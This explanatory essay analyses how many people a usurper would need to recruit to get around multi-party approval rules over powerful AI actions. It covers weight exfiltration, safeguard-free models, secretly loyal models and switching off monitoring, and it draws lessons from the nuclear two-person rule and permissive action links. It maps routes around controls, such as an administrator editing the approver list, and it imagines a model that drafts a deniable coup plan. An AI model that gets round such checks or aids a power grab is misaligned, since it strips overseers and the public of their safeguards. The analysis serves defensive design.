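# Collusion thresholds in multi-party authorization for powerful AI actions

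## What multi-party authorization is and why the number of people matters

Multi-party authorization is a rule under which an action goes ahead only if several people approve it. A lock with two keyholes enforces the rule mechanically, while a clerk who rejects a cheque that lacks a second signature enforces it by procedure. Engineers at the British bank Monzo (2023) use the term for a process in which two of them jointly gain temporary power to change the bank's systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two-person version dual authorization, or two-person control, in its control *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Missile crews and the people who sign the root keys of the internet's naming system work under similar rules.

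Suppose five bank managers each have a key to a vault, which opens when any two of them turn their keys together. This is a 2-of-5 rule, an example of an m-of-n rule, in which any m of n named people can approve an action. Each manager is a keyholder, a person whose approval, code or physical key counts toward the m. If one manager wants to rob the vault, she already has one key and needs a colleague who will turn another, knowing what it is for. That colleague is a recruit, someone who knowingly gives help that the wrongdoer needs. A colleague she tricks is not a recruit, and neither is a sympathetic colleague whose key she doesn't need. She can choose whom to ask, so one willing colleague is enough even if the other three are incorruptible.

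The wrongdoer in the rest of this subject is a usurper, a person or small group trying to take or keep power illegitimately rather than steal money. The usurper may hold a senior post inside the organization that made the rule. Suppose an AI company requires 3 of 7 keyholders to approve some dangerous action. A usurper without a key must win over three people, and a usurper with a key must win over two. The number may be lower still if the usurper picks the keyholders or can bring about the same result without asking them. Commercial approval products have a separate role for the person who picks the approvers. In AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, the administrator who creates an approval team also sets its initial approval requirements.

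### Why seizing power has taken many people

The worry behind the count comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from an old observation about dictators, which is that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to supply the force, civil servants have to carry out the decisions, and a large workforce has to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and any who learns of a plot can report it. The authors' examples include soldiers who would not help with coups, corporate whistleblowers, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. (The next official in line did dismiss him. A refusal only stops an action if nobody more willing can take the refuser's place.)

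A coup can succeed with the support of only a minority of the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson explains how in an interview on the research podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh. On Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters need to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They might capture the radio station and announce a victory, or call the senior officers to a meeting and declare that everybody present has already agreed. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support the coup. A tenth of an army can win this way even when most of the rest would prefer the old government, because those who prefer it don't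 find out how many others do too.

Under a 3-of-7 rule, a keyholder who stays silent withholds approval, and a usurper still has to find three people willing to act. In Singh's meeting, by contrast, an officer's silence helps the plotters. This difference seems to be a large part of what a formal rule adds to the diffuse restraint that Davidson and his co-authors describe, but it holds only if the rule requires each approver to take a positive action.

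People matter again after a takeover, because soldiers who seize power still need everyone else to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one.

A usurper now needs other people's help, but capable AI could do their work instead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors. Heads of armies, governments or AI companies could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person, advancing that person's interests while appearing to serve an institution. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI with powerful abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

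All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out, as the report itself acknowledges. The danger from obedient or secretly loyal systems also depends on governments and armies using them. If the report is right about the direction of change, a usurper will need the cooperation of fewer people than before, and an approval rule makes some people necessary again at a few chosen points. Their number is very small. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, while a 3-of-7 rule has seven keyholders, of whom the usurper needs only three. With so little margin, it matters a good deal whether those three decide independently.

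### Which AI actions a usurper would want

The AI company Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was an early call for "two-party control" over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Its stated concern was theft and misuse in general. Five of the actions this control would cover are especially useful to someone trying to seize power, because each would reduce the number of people they need.

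One action that may call for several people's approval is copying the model weights out of the company. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unconstrained version. Someone trying to seize power could use a copy held elsewhere without needing any later approval, and away from colleagues who might notice how it was being used. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that building a large language model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. Its first line of defence is to give access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. Requiring a second person's approval adds a safeguard against misuse by those who do need access.

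Another is using a model without safeguards, meaning one that nobody has trained to refuse harmful requests or whose filters are switched off. When an AI system takes over an employee's job, its ability to refuse is the closest remaining substitute for the employee's, and a model without safeguards will not refuse. Such models exist for legitimate reasons. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites Anthropic's account of "helpful only" snapshots of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which existed alongside the standard model during training. The company used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers could require several people's permission for access to these versions, or could avoid making them at all. Their concern includes leaders who are not already planning a coup. A leader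 might start to consider one only after such a model had pointed out that seizing power would serve his aims and had drafted a plan that left him able to deny wrongdoing. A rule that keeps him from casually consulting the model alone might prevent that, even if it would not stop someone determined.

Someone would give a model a secret loyalty by changing what it is trained to do or whom it obeys. The change could spread, because developers use one generation of AI systems to help build the next, and systems descended from the altered model might eventually reach a government or an army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several people to review all the code that goes into building a model, but they concede in a footnote that two people could conspire, one to write the code and the other to approve it. Two colluders might therefore be enough to make a change that could affect a country's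 armed forces. Such changes are also hard to restrict, because technical staff fine-tune models (train them a little further for a particular purpose) all the time in ordinary research, and any such run could in principle produce a model that departs from its official instructions. Requiring three approvals for every run would be burdensome, and limiting the rule to important runs would require someone to decide which runs are important.

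Switching off monitoring also matters, because it protects the usurper while they do the other things. People can refuse or report only if they know what is happening, and logs of who used which model, and for what, are one of the main ways they would find out. Snowflake, a commercial data platform, addresses a similar problem with its *Multi-party Approval* feature, which lets customers require approval before anybody disables multi-factor authentication, the extra login check that protects user accounts. Every approval policy must also include a rule that protects the policy itself, so that one administrator cannot quietly turn the approvals off. The same reasoning applies to an AI company's monitoring and to its approval rules.

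The last is giving one person control of a very large amount of computing power. Computing power determines how many copies of an AI system can run at once, and so how much that person can get done without asking anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could likely run millions or billions of copies, if AI systems by then use computation as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for the average American worker. The range is very wide and the assumption is a strong one, but even the low end would be a workforce the size of a large army, which the person in charge would not have to persuade to cooperate. An approval rule would mean that several people know about the allocation before it happens.

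### Mistakes, intruders and usurpers

Organizations also adopt approval rules for reasons other than stopping a usurper, and a rule can serve those purposes well but still be weak against one. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, lists several benefits of multi-party authorization. The practice prevents mistakes, discourages employees and outsiders from attempting malicious changes, and makes attacks harder, since the attacker has to compromise another person or get a carefully disguised change past a reviewer. It also leaves a record for later investigation and reassures customers.

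To catch mistakes, the second person most needs to understand what they are reviewing. NIST's rule on dual authorization for system changes, in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, therefore asks for two qualified individuals with the expertise to judge whether a change is correct. A small number of reviewers can be enough for this purpose. If, for illustration, each reviewer independently misses one error in ten, two reviewers together miss one in a hundred. This reasoning does not apply to a usurper, who can choose which reviewers to approach. A group of seven keyholders who would refuse a bad request nine times out of ten on average can still contain three who would agree.

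Against outside attackers, the number of computers and credentials matters more than the number of people. An intruder who takes over an employee's machine may be able to approve a request in that employee's name without the employee knowing. Google's engineers point out that all the approvers in a large organization tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an intruder who can break into one may be able to break into several. Their remedy is to have the person who makes a request confirm it on a second, separately secured device, such as a phone. This helps against intruders but, as they say, does nothing by itself about insiders, since a dishonest employee will confirm the request on both devices.

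The case for using approval rules against insiders usually rests on the idea, stated in the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That is surely right as a general tendency, but the claim comes with no figures, so it leaves open how much less likely collusion is and how much protection a third or fourth person adds. NIST's dual-authorization control treats collusion as a remaining risk and suggests that organizations consider rotating the duty among different people to reduce it.

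The principle also fits most naturally where the two people are equals. A clerk who wants to steal has to sound out another clerk, who has little to gain and can go to the manager, but a usurper may be the manager. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most significant threat to an AI developer's internal security comes from insiders, especially senior executives who have the relevant permissions or can demand them. Google's engineers describe the same difficulty in much more ordinary situations, where an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing over the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. They also advise making sure, before building such a system, that the technology and the social dynamics allow someone to say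 no, since otherwise the system "is of little value".

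## How to count the people a usurper must recruit

The number written into an approval rule, such as the 3 in 3-of-7, is its nominal threshold. The effective count is the smallest number of people a usurper would have to recruit to bring about the action by any means. The two numbers are sure to match only if the usurper has no key, no allies and no way around the rule. Finding the effective count takes five steps.

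1. Fix the action. "Misusing the model" is too vague to count, but "a copy of the weights leaves the company" either happens or doesn't.
2. List every route to it, including routes that avoid the formal approval.
3. Write down whom each route needs. People who must act together are joined by AND (keyholder A and keyholder B and keyholder C). Alternatives are joined by OR (three keyholders, or one administrator).
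4. Cross out the usurper and everyone already on the usurper's side.
5. Take the route with the fewest people left.

As a formula:

effective count = minimum over all routes R of |R − U|

Here R is the set of people whose knowing help a route needs, U is the usurper's side (including the usurper), and |R − U| is the number of people in R who are not in U.

An analyst has to cross off the people already loyal to the usurper before comparing routes. Suppose one route needs four people, three of whom are already loyal, and another needs two people, neither of whom is. The usurper has to recruit only one person for the first route but two for the second, so the four-person route is more dangerous.

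It also helps to list names rather than job titles, because one person may fill two roles. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri study the equivalent rule for computer systems, that no k − 1 users may together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. In their example, Bob places an order, loses permission to place orders, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can authorize payment for his own order. A list of routes based only on current permissions would miss him. Li and colleagues also prove that enforcing such a rule directly is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case once there are many users and permissions, but a few dozen people and a handful of routes can be checked by hand.

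### A small example

In the earlier example of the AI company with a 3-of-7 rule, there are 35 routes to authorization, one for each trio of keyholders. If a usurper holds one of the seven keys, 15 of those trios include the usurper and leave two people to recruit. The other 20 leave three, so the formula gives the smaller number, 2.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) reaches the same number for a company whose cheques need three executives' signatures, where a dishonest executive "must have at least two accomplices". The paper describes how to split a secret, such as a signing key, into n pieces so that any k of them recover it. When k is 3, the secret is the constant term of a quadratic equation and each executive holds one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, but two leave every possible secret equally likely, so a dishonest executive with one accomplice learns nothing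 about the key.

Shamir also describes a version in which the president holds three pieces, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one. The nominal threshold is still 3, but it now counts pieces rather than people. The president can sign alone, and an ordinary executive needs only one recruit, either the president or a vice-president.

Blocking the action takes a different number of people. If r keyholders refuse, n − r are left, and approval becomes impossible once n − r is less than m. The smallest r that achieves this is n − m + 1, which for 3-of-7 is 5. Since the usurper holds one of the seven keys and will not refuse, five of the other six must. The company can afford one keyholder who gives in, but not two. (The two numbers are equal when n = 2m − 1, a proportion Shamir recommends for protecting keys against both loss and theft. With seven keyholders, that means 4-of-7.)

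Suppose one administrator can edit the list of keyholders, and nothing prevents the usurper from holding several entries on it. The usurper then needs to recruit only the administrator, who can add enough entries to authorize the action, so the effective count falls to 1. Even if the other six keyholders would firmly refuse, the usurper doesn't need their approval.

A check that every entry is a different real person would help. The administrator could take one of the places, but he and the usurper would still need a third person, so this route would take two recruits, the same number as the ordinary route. However, the usurper could look for the third person anywhere, not just among six appointed keyholders.

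### Fault trees, attack trees and blockchains

This way of counting comes from safety engineering. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through its possible causes, using AND where several faults must occur together and OR where any one is enough. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile.

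Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from 1963, cites a Bell study of September 1962 and applies its method to accidental and faulty launches of the missile. It does not cover collusion. It assumes that failures occur at random and starts its analysis from a system "properly connected and properly operated". A usurper chooses recruits deliberately, so a count of them can use the fault tree's structure but not its failure probabilities.

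*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of failures that causes the unwanted event, meaning that every failure in the combination is necessary. In one of its examples, two pumps supply a reactor with water through a single valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are the valve alone and the two pumps together. The administrator who can edit the list is like the valve. Adding keyholders doesn't protect against him, just as adding a third pump wouldn't help if the valve were stuck. A route that needs both the administrator and a keyholder is not minimal and can be dropped, since the administrator alone is enough.

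The handbook also shows how to find what prevents the event. Swapping the ANDs and ORs produces a second tree, whose minimal cut sets are the "minimal path sets" of the original. In the pump example, water flows as long as the valve and at least one pump are working. For a plain 3-of-7 rule, the minimal path sets are the 21 groups of five keyholders, which matches the blocking number. If the administrator can edit the list, every group must also include him. Stopping the action then takes six people, because five keyholders must refuse to approve it and the administrator must refuse to edit the list.

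Security researchers adapted the trees to deliberate attacks. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of these methods, reproduces an early "threat tree" by Weiss. In *Attack Trees* (1999), Schneier adds costs. When steps are joined by AND, their costs are added together, and when options are joined by OR, the cost is that of the cheapest one. In his example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, raising the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them.

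If each person counts as 1 and nobody appears twice on the same route, Schneier's calculation gives the number of recruits. His point about the safe applies here too. For a usurper who holds a key, changing 3-of-7 to 5-of-7 would raise the number of recruits needed on the ordinary route from two to four, but the effective count would stay at one as long as the administrator could edit the list.

The measure most similar to the effective count comes from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, and much of its appeal is that no single party should be able to control it. In 2017, Srinivasan and Lee's *Quantifying Decentralization* proposed a way to measure how decentralized a blockchain is. It lists the blockchain's essential subsystems, such as the miners who add new entries, the software and its developers, and finds the fewest entities that make up 51% of each.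 The smallest of these numbers is called the minimum Nakamoto coefficient. The smallest number matters most because an attacker who can succeed by compromising three miners doesn't need to compromise 57 exchanges.

In July 2017 the coefficient was 1 for both Bitcoin and Ethereum, because most users of each ran the same program. But an "entity" can be much larger than a person. Srinivasan and Lee point out that Bitcoin would also score 1 if the countries where mining takes place counted as a subsystem, because a Chinese government crackdown would affect most of the mining. A usurper recruits individual people, so counting them requires looking inside such entities.

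Srinivasan and Lee describe the coefficient as the smallest number of entities that can control the system, while Trail of Bits, a security company, describes it as the smallest number that can disrupt the system. Under a bare majority rule, the two numbers are about the same. Under a 3-of-7 rule, it takes three keyholders to approve an action and five to block it, so anyone citing the coefficient needs to say which number they mean.

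Writers on AI and coups have a similar idea. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the phrase "minimum viable coalition" and argues that Anthropic's Mythos model shrinks the coalition needed for targeted disruption. Such a coalition might have to carry out several actions, but the effective count covers only one. Adding the counts for separate actions can overstate how many recruits are needed. If two actions require approval under the same 3-of-7 rule, a usurper with a key can use the same two recruits for both.

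### People who act and people who keep quiet

The formula counts the people who must act, because silence counts as refusal under a 3-of-7 rule. If the company instead let the action go ahead unless five of the seven objected, five people could still block it, but a keyholder who was asleep or on holiday would help the usurper. With two keyholders away, a usurper who holds a key would face at most four objections and need no recruits.

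Other people matter to the usurper only because they might raise the alarm. An employee who reads the approval logs can't approve anything, but may have to keep quiet if the plan is to stay secret. Keeping quiet is probably easier to ask of someone than approving, because it leaves less evidence and can pass for inattention. A useful count therefore separates the people who must act from those who need only keep quiet.

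The two lists give two counts. The open number is the fewest recruits the usurper needs to complete the action even if everyone else finds out. The secret number also includes the people who must keep quiet to stop anyone else from finding out.

To see how much they can differ, suppose all seven keyholders in the example receive a notice of every request and every change to the list, and two reviewers read the logs. The action takes effect as soon as the system has the required approvals. The usurper holds one key. The administrator holds no key but can fill the list with the usurper's entries.

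| Route | Must act | Must keep quiet | Total for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 2 keyholders | 4 keyholders, 2 reviewers | 8 |
| Editing the list | 1 administrator | 6 keyholders, 2 reviewers | 9 |

The open number is 1, since a usurper who doesn't mind discovery would recruit the administrator. The secret number is 8, which comes from the ordinary approval route, where a usurper who needs secrecy would do slightly better.

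Which number matters more depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If the usurper takes control of a large block of computing power and the company can take it back the next morning, acting openly would gain the usurper only one night, unless they could use that night to stop their colleagues from intervening. To keep the computing power for longer, they would need something closer to the secret number. But if a copy of the weights has left the company, finding out the next morning doesn't bring it back. The usurper needed only one recruit, even though eight outraged people may then get the usurper sent to prison. For an action that nobody can undo, the open number matters most, though notices and logs can still deter a usurper who fears punishment.

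Boeing's fault tree for accidental launch has a similar condition. The final launch sequence cannot be reversed once it begins, so an accidental launch happens if the launch events occur before anyone can take corrective action, or if the corrective action fails.

A delay can give people that time. Suppose the approval in the example, or any change to the list, took effect only after a day, and any of the original seven keyholders could cancel it before then. The usurper would need all six others to approve or keep quiet, so the open number would rise from 1 to 6. In practice it might be lower, since a keyholder who doesn't read the notice keeps quiet without being recruited.

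Some people whose actions help a usurper may not be recruits. Li and colleagues quote Roger Needham's 1973 observation that when a mechanism needs two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise it. Of these, only a breach of trust involves a recruit, so the formula's R does not include a keyholder who is tricked into approving what looks like routine maintenance.

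Coercion is harder to classify. A keyholder who approves under threat knows what the approval is for, but the usurper didn't have to win that person over, and the keyholder may go to the police as soon as the threat is gone. It seems best to list such people separately and state what the count assumes about them. The ordinary route in the example takes two recruits if every keyholder is careful and safe from threats, and one if the usurper can trick or frighten one of them.

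### Where the count can mislead

The calculation assumes that the list of routes is complete. An overlooked route could make the true count lower than the calculated one, but not higher, so even a careful calculation gives only an upper limit. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to add any attacks they can think of, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He accepts that there is always a chance of missing one.

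The opposite mistake is to include routes that wouldn't work. Srinivasan and Lee note that Ethereum's coefficient would automatically be 1 if "founder and spokesman" counted as an essential subsystem, and a suspicious enough analyst could probably find a one-person route to almost anything. Anyone who publishes a count should therefore name the route it comes from. If they write that the count is 1 because the administrator can edit the list, other people can check the claim and the company can act on it.

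The formula also wrongly treats everyone as equally hard to recruit. The administrator might never agree to help, while two of the keyholders might owe their careers to the usurper. Recruiting those two would then be easier, but the formula would still pick the administrator. Schneier's trees allow each person to have a different price, and he adds that attackers differ too, since some are willing to go to prison and others to die.

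Nobody can reliably estimate what it would take to win over each senior staff member. A head count is cruder than such an estimate, but an outsider can check it against a list of who holds which permissions. It seems sensible to start with the head count and then look at who is on the two or three routes that need the fewest people. The chance that each person gives in matters more when choosing m, the number of approvals required, and n, the number of people who can approve.

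The effective count includes only the people who agree to help, and the usurper may have to ask more than that. Someone who needs two recruits might have to approach four, and either of the two who refuse could report the plot.

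## The count in nuclear launch: the two-person rule and permissive action links

The US military has worked for decades to ensure that nobody can set off one of its nuclear weapons alone and without orders, and it has published enough about its rules to estimate roughly how many people would have to collude to do so. The most basic rule, the two-person rule, requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Both must hold clearances, have passed a reliability screening and know the task, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized actions.

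The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Units must identify "no-lone zones", where nobody may work without a qualified partner who can promptly spot a wrong act. A guard who can't tell a correct procedure from a dangerous one therefore doesn't count as the second person, because a technician could do something forbidden in front of him unnoticed.

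For much routine work, the partner's job is to watch and object. A technician who wants to tamper with a weapon needs one recruit, who only has to keep quiet. A missile launch requires more of the second person, who has to turn a key.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), in its 2021 revision, makes the rule binding on all the services, though a safety rule for a particular weapon can authorize exceptions. The services must also keep the number of people working on a weapon to the minimum needed for the job. Each extra person is another witness, but also another person with access to the weapon whom a usurper could approach.

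The Air Force instruction makes an exception to the two-person rule, letting one person act alone if there is an immediate threat to people or to the security of the weapon. A war exercise doesn't qualify. The manual lets units depart from safety rules more generally in an emergency, but even then they may not fire a nuclear weapon or hand one to allied forces without a valid order.

Boeing's fault tree of 1963 left collusion out. The manual fills that gap by defining two separate analyses, one for accidental launches and one for deliberate ones. For the second, it defines an unauthorized launch as a deliberate launch before the execution of an emergency war order. By that definition, a launch that the president has properly ordered is not unauthorized, whatever his reasons for ordering it. (The manual is also frank about its verbs. To "prevent" something, in its glossary, means to minimize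 the possibility of it, without absolute assurance.)

### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is a long-range missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos. Bruce Blair, a researcher who had served as a launch officer in Montana, wrote in *Loose cannons* (2020) that his squadron had 50 missiles and five buried launch capsules, each able to back up the others. Two officers staff each capsule, so ten people control the squadron. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) gives the same figure.

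The two officers in a capsule must turn a key and a set of launch switches at the same moment. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a South Dakota capsule where the switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to work both. A successful turn sends the missiles one "launch vote". According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force missile base, a launch takes two votes from separate crews, and so four officers.

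This is a 2-of-5 rule in which every keyholder is a pair of people, which makes it stricter than a plain 4-of-10 rule. Suppose the usurper is one of the ten officers. Under a 4-of-10 rule, he could recruit any three of his nine colleagues, which gives him 84 possible trios. With the pairing, only four trios work, because he needs his own crewmate and both members of one other crew. If his crewmate won't collude, his own key is useless and he has to recruit four officers in two other capsules.

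Blocking a launch through the capsules also takes four people. A launch needs votes from two of the squadron's five crews, and a crew cannot vote if either officer refuses to turn a key. One refusal in each of four capsules therefore leaves only one crew able to vote.

That last sentence needs a second look from the Air Force's side, because the designers didn't want refusals to work.

If missile crews disobey a real order, the missiles can accept radio commands from an airborne command post instead, so even ten refusals might not stop a launch. According to the Park Service, the second vote can also come from such an aircraft. Neither account gives the number of people needed on board. The count of four therefore applies only to the route through two capsules, and another route could require fewer people.

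According to Wiese, a crew can also try to inhibit a launch, not just withhold its vote, but several capsules together can override it. He presents the override as a way to keep one dissenting crew from obstructing the president, but it also limits what one honest crew can do against a conspiracy. Wiese doesn't say how many crews an override takes. If it takes two, the four officers who could cast the launch votes could also overrule a single objecting crew. If it takes three, that crew's objection would raise the number of officers needed from four to six.

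### Permissive action links

The people who hold the keys and votes all work in the same squadron. Codes involve someone outside it, and the US first committed to them on a large scale because of weapons in Europe.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the correct code. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied the declassified record, explains the worries behind it in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). Allies physically held some American weapons. Congress doubted the stability of France, and the idea of German access to nuclear weapons alarmed the Soviet Union less than 20 years after the Second World War. The Pentagon also wanted short-range nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where an invading army might overrun the units that held them and a desperate junior officer might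 fire one without permission.

In May 1962, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on the usefulness of PALs that gave options for installing them, with estimated costs and completion dates. Eight days later Kennedy chose one of the options, and *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to obtaining PALs for all nuclear weapons, for both American and allied forces, that were in NATO commands or on their way there.

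Suppose two soldiers guard a weapon abroad and could use it together. If a PAL locks the weapon and an officer at a distant headquarters holds the code, a usurper needs the help of all three. The local commander can give orders to the two soldiers, who share his danger if enemy tanks are approaching, but he has no authority over the officer at headquarters. Adding a third soldier from the same unit would also raise the nominal threshold from two to three, but would probably protect the weapon less.

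NATO's procedure for allied units adds another chain of command. Under the Department of Defense manual, the American custodians hand over a weapon only after a valid order arrives through both NATO and US channels. According to the manual, the locks themselves are expected only to "delay" a deliberate unauthorized act.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes PALs that require two different codes at nearly the same time, so that no one person can arm the weapon. If two people at headquarters each know one code, the example needs four people rather than three. If one officer knows both, it still needs three.

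Bellovin stresses that PALs were a response to the physical capture of weapons and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". Kennedy's memorandum supports him, since it covers weapons in NATO commands but not the missiles in silos at home. Historian Alex Wellerstein instead treats PALs in *The President and the Bomb* (2016) as part of a broader effort to ensure that only the president could decide to use the bomb. The two accounts overlap, because the memorandum included American forces in Europe and Bellovin accepts that PALs also restrained desperate junior officers.

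A PAL locks the warhead, while a separate system controls the missile's launch. Blair and his co-authors write that crews unlock the PALs on silo and submarine warheads before fitting them to the missiles. For Minuteman, a PAL therefore adds nobody to the count of four officers in the capsules. If anyone outside the squadron has to take part, it is because of the code that enables the missile.

### Eight zeros and a sleeping officer

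Today the missile crew receives that code from outside, with the launch order, so four willing officers cannot launch without someone who can supply it. One of the officers Wiese interviewed compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol, and the launch votes that follow to pulling the trigger.

Blair maintained that this was untrue for years. In a statement of March 2015, he wrote that the code was eight zeros until 1977, that every crew knew it, and that the launch checklist included a step to make sure the panel was set to it. The Air Force had already told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

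Blair's evidence comes mostly from Air Force documents. He quotes a technical manual, in force from June 1973, that gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting. The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. By his account, a March 1978 revision was the first manual in the series to mention unlock codes and instruct the crew to insert one. Perhaps the Air Force did not regard a row of zeros as a code, in which case its denial could be narrowly accurate. Bellovin thought Blair had confused PALs with launch controls, but the zeros did not surprise him, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a failed lock might prevent a launch.

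Blair quotes a passage that seems more important than the digits. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force at the time, said in its official history for 1977 that it needed to end the capsule's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from it. If the code was in the capsule, it added nobody to the count, whether it was eight zeros or a random number that changed every week, because the crew already had everything the formal procedure required.

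According to Blair, the change came from a plan to save money by employing fewer crews and had little to do with usurpers. Each officer would be on duty more often, so the command decided to make the shifts bearable by letting one crew member sleep. That conflicted with the two-person rule, which relies on two people watching each other. A programme nicknamed Rivet Save solved the problem by removing the enable code from the capsules and installing new panels that would enable the missiles only after the crew had received the code in a launch order.

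Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rule, and that their superiors had ignored it. His account implies that for some years a launch might have required fewer willing people than the rules said. After 1977 the check inside the capsule was formally weaker, but a crew member attempting an unauthorized launch also needed help from another level of command. That seems a good exchange, because a sleeping colleague can't stop a launch, while withholding a code doesn't require the person who holds it to stay awake in the capsule.

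The outside code protects only while the crews don't have it. Blair, Philippe and Weiner point out that a president who orders a limited nuclear strike has reasons to release more codes than the strike needs, in case communications fail before a second order. Crews might then hold a code that works for all their missiles. The squadron's count would fall back to four officers until the military replaced the codes, which often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for a submarine at sea.

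An unauthorized launch could also start with the people who send the codes. Blair writes in *Loose cannons* that the military has always held the launch authorization codes, and that officers like him would not have known whether a valid order really came from the president. If an order from a command post looked genuine, the crews would turn their keys in good faith. A usurper would therefore need to recruit only the people required at the command post, and Blair does not say how many that is.

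### The president needs nobody's agreement

These thresholds protect against people below the president but not against the president, who can order a launch alone. The Department of Defense describes the president as the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, and its procedures are designed for carrying out a genuine order quickly.

Many people still have to act before a launch, but none of them has the job of judging whether the order is wise. According to Blair, the president gives the order to the Pentagon's war room, where an officer checks the president's identity with a code from a card that the president or an aide carries. The war room then sends a short message containing the order and the unlock codes directly to the crews. A prepared attack could begin within minutes.

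A president acting as a usurper therefore needs no recruits, as long as everyone follows the procedure. Dozens of people may knowingly help launch the missiles, but obeying a valid order is already their duty, so the president doesn't have to win any of them over. That includes the four officers a general would have to draw into a conspiracy to get the same launch.

In *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017), Wellerstein concludes that a president's launch order does not require the secretary of defense's agreement. Many people have believed that it does, and a 1974 Pentagon directive seems to support them, since it places the secretary in the chain of command between the president and the military. But Wellerstein found a 2015 Air Force doctrine document in which the order passes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders. He also helped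 a radio programme ask William Perry, a former secretary of defense, who answered that the secretary was not in the chain. According to Blair, even the chairman plays no personal part, because the message only passes through his organization.

Somebody could disobey a launch order. Perry thought the chairman might try, at the risk of a court martial. A former head of Strategic Command, which now directs US nuclear forces, has argued that officers could refuse an order that broke the laws of war. But Wellerstein describes relying on disobedience as "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient". The military does not select or train people to refuse orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force removed him.

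Blair reports that during the Watergate scandal the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told the Pentagon to contact him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from President Nixon. Wellerstein, writing in 2016, doubted that historians had substantiated the story and thought such an instruction would have been unconstitutional. If the story is true, Nixon's count rose from zero to one for a time without his knowledge, on the authority of a man he could have dismissed.

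The president has not always been the only person who could order the use of nuclear weapons. Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior officers advance authority to use them if an enemy had attacked with nuclear weapons and the country's leaders were dead or out of contact. Kennedy issued no new instructions but left Eisenhower's in place. The aim was to ensure that an attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation. Under those conditions, a general would have needed to recruit no more people than the president did. Blair writes that this authority was withdrawn in about 1993.

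Leaving the decision to one person began as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, President Truman forbade further atomic bombings without his explicit permission, and through the early Cold War the military was generally keener to use the bomb than the president was. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), Wellerstein lists the arguments people now give for keeping the arrangement. An incoming attack might leave only minutes to decide. If several people had to agree, an enemy might doubt that retaliation would follow, or might try to kill one of them. Some also believe that only one person can act decisively, and others that civilians must control the military.

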